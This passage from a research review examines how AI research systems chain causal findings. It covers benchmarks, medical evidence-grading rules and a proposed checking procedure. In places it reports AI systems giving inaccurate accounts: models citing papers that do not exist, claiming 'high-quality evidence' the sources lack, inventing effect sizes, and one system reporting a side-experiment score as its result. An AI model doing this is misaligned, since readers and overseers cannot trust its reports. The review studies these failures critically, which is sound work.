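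The data recorded only gene activity, not whether the fat molecule had moved or whether immune cells were eating the neurons. The researchers found the same two changes in a second mouse dataset and a similar pattern in human brains, but these checks covered only the two ends of the chain, not the steps between them. The researchers, not the AI system, made the labelling error of writing that the discovery "establishes a novel mechanism".

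### Robin and a drug for blindness

Some of the same researchers had already built Robin, a system for finding treatments. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used it to look for a drug for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. A layer of cells behind the eye's light-sensitive cells clears away their debris. Robin read the literature and proposed treating the disease by making this layer clear debris faster. It suggested drugs, people tested them on cells in the laboratory, and Robin analysed the results. The best candidate was ripasudil, which some patients already use as eye drops for glaucoma.

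X is ripasudil, M is the clearing of debris and Y is loss of sight. The experiments measured the first link, though only in cultured cells. The second link is an assumption based on papers about how the disease develops. Slow clearance might contribute to the disease, or it might only be an effect of it, in which case speeding up clearance would not save anyone's sight. A follow-up experiment found that the drug increased the activity of a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells, which adds detail to the first link but is not evidence for the second. Ripasudil remains a candidate treatment until a trial measures its effect on the sight of patients with the disease.

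### Mapping claims without merging them

*PROMETHEUS* (Mahadevan, 2026) describes a system that maps the causal claims in a body of papers and shows where they disagree, whereas Kosmos and Robin each try to reach a conclusion. A language model extracts each claim along with its source and setting. The system then groups the claims by context, such as a species or a period, and builds a small predictive model for each context. Where two contexts overlap, it compares their models and marks whether they agree, whether they contradict each other, or whether there is too little evidence to tell.

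The underlying mathematics comes from *sheaves*, which describe when local pieces fit together into a whole. Similarly, any two pages of a road atlas that show the same town must show the same roads through it.

Some papers on ocean warming might report that heat makes fish migrate, others that it disrupts their food supply, and others that certain species adapt. The summary "warming reduces fish populations" would hide these differences. Keeping the claims separate helps users judge whether findings transport from one population to another, because they can see that the evidence for one link comes from tropical fish and the evidence for the next from Arctic fish.

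But claims that fit together do not necessarily form a sound chain. In the earlier example of a population in two halves, the chained estimate had the wrong sign even though the two experiments would pass a consistency check. Mahadevan accepts a version of this point, saying that the system's tests of interventions are internal to its models unless someone adds outside data and causal assumptions.

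In one case study, PROMETHEUS used data and code published with a paper on rivers in the Indus Valley to calculate what would have happened with less drought. Such a result is only as reliable as the paper's own model. Mahadevan presents the system as a tool for researchers whose value a single benchmark score could not capture.

### Tests of single links

Controlled tests give better estimates of how often AI systems make mistakes than featured discoveries do. *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (Ahmed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 17 claims that one condition causes another, taken from earlier research on diabetic patients. Clinicians had judged 11 of the claims to be supported and six unsupported.

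Most models accepted all 11 supported claims, but none rejected more than three of the six unsupported ones. Five of the eight models got 12 of the 17 answers right, one more than they would have by always answering "yes". The models may have accepted unsupported claims partly because they were prompted to imagine that they were trying to provide evidence for the hypothesis.

The references were worse. Only 28 of the 48 papers Gemini 2.5 Pro cited existed, and none of the 46 Mistral cited did. The models, which also included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2024 and 2025, and several answered from memory, according to their output. The results are therefore little evidence of how current systems that search the web perform. They concern link errors, because each question was about a single cause and effect.

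*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much larger test called SciConBench. Its questions come from Cochrane reviews, which collect and assess the trials on a medical question. By October 2026, it had 9,214 questions. For each one, an AI system searches the web and writes a paragraph, which a language model then compares with the review.

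The comparison splits each text into single facts. *Precision* is the share of the system's facts that the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share that it contradicts. *Recall* is the share of facts in the review's conclusion that the system's answer covers. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only if both are high. Suppose an answer contains 20 facts, of which the review supports 10 and contradicts 2. Its precision is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the review's conclusion contains 10 facts and the answer covers 4 of them, the answer's recall is 0.4 and its F1 is about 0.42.

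The researchers also block the review and papers published after it. Without this "clean room", a system can find the answer and copy it. In the first round of tests, on 268 recent reviews, OpenAI's o3-deep-research had the best F1 in both conditions, with 0.508 when it could find the review and 0.337 when it couldn't.

Newer models have done better. In the September 2026 results, on 185 reviews, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411. Six other recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, scored between 0.299 and 0.324. Submitting the reviewers' own conclusions scores 0.95, so the scoring program alone doesn't explain the low scores.

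A true statement counts against precision if the review doesn't mention it, so an F1 of 0.411 doesn't mean that most of what the model writes is false. In the clean room, the reviews supported 45% of the facts from o3-deep-research, contradicted 6% and did not settle the other 49%. But its answers contained about 30 facts each, so 73% of the answers included at least one contradicted fact.

Many mistakes came from misusing evidence that the system had already found. Jung and colleagues read 20 records of systems at work and found failures of this kind in 18. Some systems claimed that a treatment works even after retrieving a review that called the evidence "very uncertain". Others reported precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources.

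Gemini 3 Pro appears to have made a labelling error when asked whether the DASH diet, which is rich in fruit and vegetables, prevents cardiovascular disease. It wrote that "high-quality evidence" showed that the diet reduced both risk factors and the disease. The diet does lower blood pressure, but the Cochrane review found that its effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths was still uncertain because there were too few good long-term trials. The model may have chained the diet's effect on blood pressure to the effect of blood pressure on disease, then presented the conclusion as if trials had measured it, but the answer alone doesn't show whether it did so.

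SciConBench measures link errors and some labelling errors, but not composition errors. Most of its questions are about treatments that reviewers assess through trials of the treatment itself, so answering them doesn't normally require a chain.

### Finding causes in simulated systems

In *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), models run experiments instead of reading papers. Each task describes a system that has started to perform badly, such as a greenhouse or a hospital ward. The model can run up to 15 experiments on about 25 controls before recommending a fix. A simulator contains the true causes, so it can calculate whether the fix would work.

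The simulated systems include several of the problems that make chained estimates fail. The table shows the percentage of systems that each of three current models fixed.

| Type of system | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confounder makes a harmless variable look like the cause | 53 | 61 | 61 |
| A control improves the reported outcome but not the true one | 72 | 78 | 72 |
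| A control helps only within a certain range of doses | 37 | 72 | 61 |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The figures for the two GPT-6 models come from 18 attempts at each type, so 6% is a single success. The subgroup systems are closest to the composition errors described earlier, but their results are hard to interpret because each system also has a second cause that needs its own fix. In three attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 worked out exactly which subgroup to treat but missed the other cause.

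Across all the models tested, only 55% of working fixes came with a correct account of the causes. GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall, fixed 53% of systems. A simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them fixed 51%.

The same paper includes an easier test in which the question names the effect to estimate. Nine of 17 models got at least 96% of these questions right with at least one setup. Choosing what to test therefore seems much harder for them than interpreting the result.

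In ACED, a model that suspects a trap can change X and see what happens to the outcome, which someone with only two papers cannot do. ACED therefore does not measure how well a model chains published findings, but its results do suggest that recent models can recognise a misleading surrogate fairly often when they can experiment.

### Testing the combination itself

A test for composition errors needs chains in which each link is true but the conclusion is false. *Com²* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with a benchmark about chains of everyday events. It includes cases of *scene drift*, where the two links are true in different settings. For example, a fire sets off sprinklers, and sprinklers make grass grow, but the sprinklers a fire sets off are indoors. It also includes threshold effects. For example, a shower raises a river, and a rising river can flood a town, but the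 shower is too light to cause a flood. Language models available in early 2025 struggled with the benchmark's longer chains of consequences, though extra training and longer reasoning helped.

Something close to scene drift can happen in research when two papers use the same word for different measurements of the mediator M. Common sense is enough to notice that indoor sprinklers don't water a lawn, but it doesn't help when a drug raises M mainly in people for whom M is harmful and neither paper reports results for those people separately.

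None of the tests described here gives a system two accurate research reports that it should refuse to combine. A simulator like the one in ACED could supply such a pair by creating a population, running one experiment on X and another on M, and writing up both results accurately. It could then calculate the true effect of X on Y and compare it with the system's answer.

Such a test would need careful scoring, because a system could give a confident answer that was right only by luck. Yin and colleagues constructed two populations that would produce identical reports, but X raises Y in one and lowers it in the other. No system could tell from the reports which population they described. The best response would be to say that the reports do not determine the effect and to state the assumption under which the product of the links would be correct.

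## How an automated pipeline should check and flag a chained inference

Developers have no test of whether an AI system will refuse to combine evidence unsoundly, so a pipeline that reads papers and draws conclusions needs explicit rules. Medical institutions have written rules for combining evidence, but applying them takes human judgement. Some recent AI systems automatically trace claims to their sources, but they mostly check one claim at a time.

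### Rules that medical reviewers already use

GRADE is a widely used system for rating the certainty of medical evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Reviewers first specify the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome they are asking about. Evidence that differs on any of these is *indirect*, and reviewers may lower its rating. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) advises them to judge how likely the difference is to change the effect substantially.

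According to Guyatt and colleagues, differences between patients seldom justify a lower rating, because a treatment's relative effect is usually similar across groups. Reliance on a surrogate outcome often justifies one, because improving a surrogate often fails to help patients. The rating drops by one or two levels, depending on how likely Y is to follow M. In people with kidney failure, for example, disturbed calcium and phosphate can lead to fractures. As evidence about fractures, a trial that measured only calcium and phosphate is rated two levels lower, while one that measured bone density may be rated only one level lower. Even a chain of excellent trials would therefore usually be rated moderate at best.

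The advice about patients needs care when the links are absolute effects, because these depend on baseline risk. A drug that cuts everyone's risk of stroke by a fifth prevents 2 strokes per 100 people whose risk is 10%, but only 0.2 per 100 people whose risk is 1%.

*Core GRADE 5* includes an example of a chain, although it presents it as a difference between patients. Reviewers wanted to know whether mechanical heart valves cause more bleeding than tissue valves in people on dialysis. Direct comparisons gave only very uncertain evidence. But people with mechanical valves need long-term drugs against clotting, and people with tissue valves do not, so the reviewers pooled five trials of warfarin against placebo in other patients. Warfarin multiplied the rate of bleeding by 2.99 (95% interval 1.46 to 6.13), and the reviewers rated the evidence that mechanical valves increase bleeding as moderate.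 The first link, from valve type to drug use, is nearly certain because doctors prescribe the drugs because of the valve. It is more certain that mechanical valves increase bleeding than that they triple it, since people on dialysis may respond to warfarin differently.

Core GRADE omits numerical models of how a surrogate affects an outcome because Guyatt and colleagues expect them to add little rigour. A panel can decline to multiply the effect estimates in a chain, but a program will multiply any two it has unless a rule stops it.

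The US Preventive Services Task Force, which recommends screening and other preventive care, draws an *analytic framework* for each topic. This is a diagram with arrows from the people offered a service, through intermediate results, to their health. USPSTF's *Procedure Manual Section 6. Methods for Arriving at a Recommendation* lists six questions to ask about the evidence for each arrow:

1. Do the studies have a suitable design?
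2. How good are they?
3. Do they apply to ordinary patients in US primary care?
4. How many are there, how large are they, and are their results precise?
5. Do they agree?
6. Does anything else help, such as a fit with known biology?

The Task Force then rates the evidence as convincing, adequate or inadequate. It considers the link from an intermediate outcome to health only when better evidence is lacking, and it says the evidence for that link is "very unlikely" to be convincing because it is usually observational. A strong association in a cross-sectional survey would probably not even be rated adequate.

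The whole chain then gets its own rating, which can be lower than the rating of any part. For cognitive screening, the Task Force found adequate evidence that some interventions improved some measures. But it judged the overall evidence of benefit inadequate, because few data showed that the improvements mattered to patients, and important outcomes were missing. When the Task Force extrapolates to fill a gap, it must publish its reasons with the recommendation.

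Reviews of screening and diagnostic tests often depend on *linked evidence*, which combines a test's accuracy with the benefit of treating the people it identifies. According to the manual, reviewers should consider whether the test finds the harmful form of the disease. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 have a cancer, and 4 of the 10 would die of it. A test finds 8 of the 10, and early treatment prevents half the deaths among those found. If the test finds deadly and harmless cancers at the same rate, it prevents 4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6 deaths. But if it finds all 6 harmless cancers and only 2 of the 4 deadly ones, it prevents 1. The test detects 80% of cancers in both cases, so reviewers also need evidence that it finds the patients the treatment helps.

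### Tracing AI-written claims to their sources

*Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) describes a Google prototype that carries out computational research and writes papers about it. The prototype tags each factual claim with a source, such as a published paper or a line in an experiment's log, and a program compares the claim with that source. Meng and Pfister require every claim to have a recorded chain of evidence that supports it.

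The technical paper, *ScientistOne* by Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), uses an earlier name for the system and distinguishes four types of claim: citations, numbers, descriptions of methods, and conclusions. A conclusion must follow from other claims "through verifiable reasoning". The researchers also built an audit that they applied to 15 papers from each of five AI systems. Three of its checks gave these results:

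| System | Reported scores that matched a re-run | References that did not exist | Papers whose described method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |

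The fourth check is for solutions that break the rules of the task. Meng and colleagues caution that AI Scientist-v2 was poorly suited to these tasks, which lowered its score for matching methods to code.

Checks like these would catch many link errors. One AI Scientist-v2 paper reported a score of 25.39, which came from a side experiment, when the submitted solution had scored 22.79. A pipeline makes the same mistake if it presents a subgroup effect as the result of the whole trial.

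But none of the four checks tests whether a conclusion follows from its premises. ScientistOne uses a language model to look for overstatement while it drafts, though it still misses phrases such as "near-optimal". Its main tests were also computing problems whose answers a program can score, which isn't possible for an effect that nobody has measured.

A citation for each link does not support the composed claim. A pipeline could cite the Liverpool menu trial for the first link and the pooled sodium trials for the second, and both citations would pass, but the estimate of 0.17 mmHg appears in neither source. It depends on assumptions about direct effects, confounders and populations, which need their own evidence.

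Other designs have the same gap. *Causal-Enhanced AI Agents for Medical Research Screening* (Ngo and Rahgozar, 2026) describes an agent that draws causal diagrams about exercise and dementia, with a published source for every arrow. The agent scored 95% on ten questions about 234 abstracts, while a language model without the abstracts scored 34%. The questions covered matters such as how many weeks a programme lasted, but none tested whether a path from exercise through a growth protein and brain volume to memory holds from end to end.

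Requiring a source for every arrow can even make a diagram less trustworthy, because the rule leaves out every confounder that nobody has studied.

In *HypER*, Vasu, Basu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to find where a chain of papers breaks. They count a chain as valid if each paper cites the one before and depends on it or takes inspiration from it. This test traces how an idea developed and doesn't establish whether the effects combine, so a series of papers that build on one another could pass and still give an effect with the wrong sign. The test would also reject Swanson's fish-oil chain, because the two groups of papers had no connection.

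Better records would at least make the inference visible. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues that a synthesis should separate reported observations, statistical analyses, causal interpretations, the original researchers' hypotheses, and conclusions generated by the AI system. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) argues for a similar separation in the study of texts, so that readers can check each move from a quotation to an interpretation. King adds that a path through the literature has value only if evidence supports each step and the whole path gives a coherent mechanism or prediction. But coherence is too weak a test for a causal chain. Doctors had a coherent reason to prescribe encainide and flecainide after heart attacks, yet the drugs increased deaths.

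*Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) offers a practical format for these records. It stores each claim with its evidence, assumptions, uncertainty, location in the source, and whether a person has checked it. Claims that only a model has extracted get a default confidence of 0.75. If that were the probability that a claim is right, and errors were independent, both links of a two-link chain would be right only 56% of the time.

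### A procedure for checking a chain

The table combines these rules with methods from earlier sections. No institution has published the whole procedure, and nobody has tested it. The right-hand column shows which parts have a source and which are proposals.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Search for direct evidence about X and Y | USPSTF and Guyatt and colleagues |
| 2. Record each link's design, population, dose, duration and measure of M | The record follows *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery*; the causal fields are a proposal |
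| 3. Draw the causal diagram, and justify every arrow left out | The diagrams are Pearl's; making omission the exception is a proposal |
| 4. Test whether the evidence identifies the effect | Karvanen and colleagues |
| 5. Look for direct effects and shared effect modifiers | VanderWeele's account of the surrogate paradox |
| 6. Vary the assumptions | King recommends sensitivity analysis in general |
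| 7. Assign a label | A proposal, using GRADE's vocabulary |

The pipeline should search for direct evidence on X and Y under all their common names, including in trials of X that recorded Y as a minor outcome. King warns that failing to find a paper does not show that none exists, so the output should read "no study found", with the search date and the databases searched. If direct evidence exists but is weak, the pipeline can show it beside the chain, as the heart valve review did.

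**The record.** For the menu chain, the record would look like this:

| | First link | Second link |
|---|---|---|
| Design | One randomised trial | 133 randomised trials |
| Population | Lunch customers in a Liverpool pub | 12,197 trial participants |
| Change in sodium | About 8 mmol | 130 mmol a day on average |
| Duration | One meal | Two weeks or less for more than half of the results |
| Measure of M | Salt eaten at lunch | Sodium in a whole day's urine |

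The last row shows a gap that a reader could miss by seeing only the two correct citations. Diners who ate less salt at lunch may have eaten more at dinner, and nobody measured their intake over the whole day.

The record also needs an exact description of X. Guyatt and colleagues discuss a trial that randomly invited some of its 84,000 participants to have a colonoscopy. The invitation cut the risk of bowel cancer by 18%. Many people declined, and an analysis of the Norwegian participants estimated that having a colonoscopy cut the risk by 45%, though this estimate had a greater risk of bias. If the record describes X only as "colonoscopy", the pipeline could use either number in a chain.

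A cautious pipeline would start with a causal diagram that includes every plausible direct effect and hidden common cause, and remove one only for a stated reason. With this default, most chains will at first fail the next step, which checks whether the effect is identifiable. If removing an arrow makes the effect identifiable, the pipeline should show the assumption behind the removal next to the estimate.

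Do-search, a program that looks for a formula for the causal effect, can check identifiability once the pipeline has listed what each study measured. If it finds no formula because a hidden cause may affect both M and Y, the pipeline can multiply the effect on M by the effect of M on Y only if it assumes that the two effects vary independently from person to person and states that assumption.

**Direct effects and effect modifiers.** The pipeline should search for other effects of X, such as side effects, and for other effects of whatever treatment changed M in the second study. It should also compare the two studies' subgroup results. If age changes both links, the pipeline should multiply the two effect estimates within each age group before averaging across groups.

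If earlier trials of similar treatments measured both M and Y, the pipeline can use resilience measures to estimate the risk that the sign will reverse. If it only has separate evidence for each of the two links, it has to vary each assumption directly and check how the estimate changes.

### Working out the uncertainty

Suppose a school wants to know whether reading tutoring (X) raises history exam scores (Y). Trials show that tutoring raises reading scores (M) by 0.5 standard deviations. Other trials show that each standard deviation increase in reading scores raises history scores by 0.4 standard deviations. All the trials used the same scales in similar pupils, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. The chained estimate is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 standard deviations.

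An error of 0.1 in the first link changes the product by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. An error of 0.1 in the second changes it by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the product is approximately

√(0.04² + 0.05²) = 0.064

The 95% interval is 0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.064, or about 0.07 to 0.33. It accounts only for chance variation in the two sets of trials.

Tutoring might also affect history directly, because pupils may miss history lessons to attend or pick up study habits that help in every subject. If the direct effect could be as large as 0.1 in either direction, the range runs from about −0.03 to 0.43.

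Pupils may also differ in how they respond. Suppose the effect at each link varies between pupils with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the correlation between the two effects could be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5. Their covariance is then between −0.045 and 0.045, since 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.045.

| What the range allows for | Range for the effect |
|---|---|
| Chance variation only | 0.07 to 0.33 |
| A direct effect of up to 0.1 as well | −0.03 to 0.43 |
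| A covariance of up to 0.045 as well | −0.07 to 0.47 |

The limits on the direct effect and the covariance are judgements, so the lower two ranges aren't 95% intervals. A pipeline should report where those limits came from. It can also calculate what would overturn the conclusion. Here, a harmful direct effect of 0.07 would bring the lower end of the first interval to zero. A teacher can probably judge whether missed lessons could do that much harm, even if no paper reports that effect.

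### Four labels

*Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* sets out the standard wording for each GRADE rating. A treatment "reduces" a risk if certainty is high, "probably" does if it is moderate, and "may" if it is low. At the lowest level, the treatment's effects are "very uncertain". A chained claim should usually get "probably" at most, because its evidence about Y is indirect.

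| Label | Condition | What a reader would see |
|---|---|---|
| Directly studied | At least one study changed or compared X and measured Y | "In a randomised trial of 400 pupils, tutoring raised history scores by 0.25 standard deviations (95% interval 0.05 to 0.45)." |
| Chained and identifiable under stated assumptions | A formula gives the effect, the studies supply what it needs, and there is a good reason to accept each assumption | "No study found has measured tutoring's effect on history scores. Two sets of trials suggest that it probably raises them by about 0.20 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.33), if it works only through reading and the two effects vary independently between pupils." |
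| Chained with sign only | Both links are causal, neither is likely to reverse in a substantial group, and any direct effect probably points the same way | "No study found has measured tutoring's effect on history scores. It may raise them, because it improves reading, but nobody knows by how much." |
| Hypothesis only | Anything weaker | "Tutoring might affect history scores through reading. No study found has tested this, and the existing evidence does not settle the direction." |

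A chain built from the same two numbers can fall under any of the last three labels. If the school holds tutoring after hours and nothing suggests another route to history scores, the estimate of 0.20 can stand. If tutoring also teaches study habits, the true effect is probably larger, so only its direction is reliable. If pupils miss history lessons for tutoring and this could lower their history scores by as much as 0.1, the chain is a hypothesis.

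A sentence that calls an effect "directly studied" must also name the study design, because the phrase describes the kind of evidence but not its quality. An observational comparison of X and Y, for example, may be badly confounded.

The menu chain would get the lowest label, although both of its links come from randomised trials. Nobody measured diners' salt intake over the whole day, and the reduction at lunch was uncertain.

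### When to withhold a number

A precise figure is easy to quote without the assumptions behind it. The pipeline should therefore print one only with the second label or with direct evidence. In particular, it should withhold the product if:

- the diagram gives no formula and no defensible further assumption supplies one
- the studies measured M differently and nobody knows how to convert between the measures
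- X changes M by an amount, or over a range, that the second study did not test
- either link is only an association
- plausible changes to the assumptions reverse the sign.

The 0.17 mmHg estimate is too weak to give a restaurant owner, but the pipeline can keep it in its records because it shows researchers how large a trial of menus and blood pressure would have to be.

Withdrawing a chained claim takes less evidence than making one. Guyatt and colleagues describe antibody drugs that reduced deaths from COVID-19 in trials during 2020 and 2021. When laboratory tests showed that the drugs neutralised the omicron variant poorly, a World Health Organization panel strongly recommended against them without waiting for new trials. If the drugs work by neutralising the virus, the failure of that one link is enough reason to expect little benefit.

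### Longer chains

Each extra link makes the estimate smaller and adds assumptions. In this example, every link is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1, and for the last column, each link also has an independent 80% chance of being sound.

| Links | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval | Arrows that must be absent because they would skip a step | Chance that every link is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
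| 2 | 0.25 | 0.11 to 0.39 | 1 | 64% |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.21 | 3 | 51% |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.11 | 6 | 41% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.004 to 0.06 | 10 | 33% |

None of the intervals includes zero, but they don't account for what is in the other columns. A direct effect of 0.1 is less than half of the two-link estimate and more than three times the five-link one. The pipeline should therefore treat a chain of three or more links as a hypothesis at first. It can try to shorten the chain by searching for studies that span several steps. For example, a trial that measured how exercise changes brain volume can replace separate estimates of how exercise changes a growth protein and how that protein changes brain volume.

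### The cost of too many warnings

A pipeline could avoid false conclusions by marking every chained inference as a hypothesis, but it would then hide useful evidence. Guyatt and colleagues complain that guideline panels sometimes conclude there is no evidence for a treatment in children when there is good evidence in adults. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, trials in patients with similar lung failure from other causes supported reasonable recommendations. But the enthusiasm for hydroxychloroquine also came from indirect evidence, so a pipeline has to distinguish indirect evidence that can support a recommendation from indirect evidence that can't.

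Suppose a pipeline produces 1,000 chained claims, and 100 have the wrong sign. If every claim carries the same warning, readers can't tell which to doubt and will soon ignore the warning. If the pipeline instead marks 200 claims as hypotheses, and 80 of those have the wrong sign, the error rate is 40% among marked claims and 2.5% among the rest. Developers can measure these rates by saving each chained claim and checking it when somebody publishes a direct study.

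Deleting weak claims can also discard useful research ideas. Meng and colleagues describe a writing program that removes claims it can't support, while Meng and Pfister say the program restates them more cautiously. Restating is better for chains, because two sound links can still suggest a worthwhile study even if the product of their estimated effects means little.

### The study that would replace the chain

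The best replacement for a chained inference is a trial that randomises X and measures both M and Y in the same people. It captures every route from X to Y, and measuring M helps to explain the result. Sometimes an existing trial lacks only Y. For example, if researchers have randomised pupils to tutoring and measured their reading, they may be able to get the pupils' history scores from school records.

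A direct trial of only 400 pupils would give a narrower range than the chain, without requiring a guess about the size of the direct effect. With 200 pupils individually assigned to each group, the estimated effect on history scores would have a standard error of about 0.1, so the interval would extend 0.20 either side of the estimate. The chain's range extends 0.23 either side once it allows for a direct effect.

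More research on the links would help less. Halving the second link's standard error would narrow the first interval to 0.11–0.29, and halving the first link's would narrow it to 0.09–0.31. Neither would show whether missing history lessons does any harm.

When a direct trial is impractical, the next best study tests the assumption the conclusion depends on most. Karvanen and colleagues suggest using do-search to find additional data that would make an effect identifiable. A pipeline could add each feasible study to the list of inputs, rerun do-search and check whether it returns a formula. For the menus, repeating the pub trial and collecting each diner's urine for the following day would cost far less than a trial large enough to detect a change in blood pressure. It would also show whether people who eat less salt at lunch make up for it at dinner.
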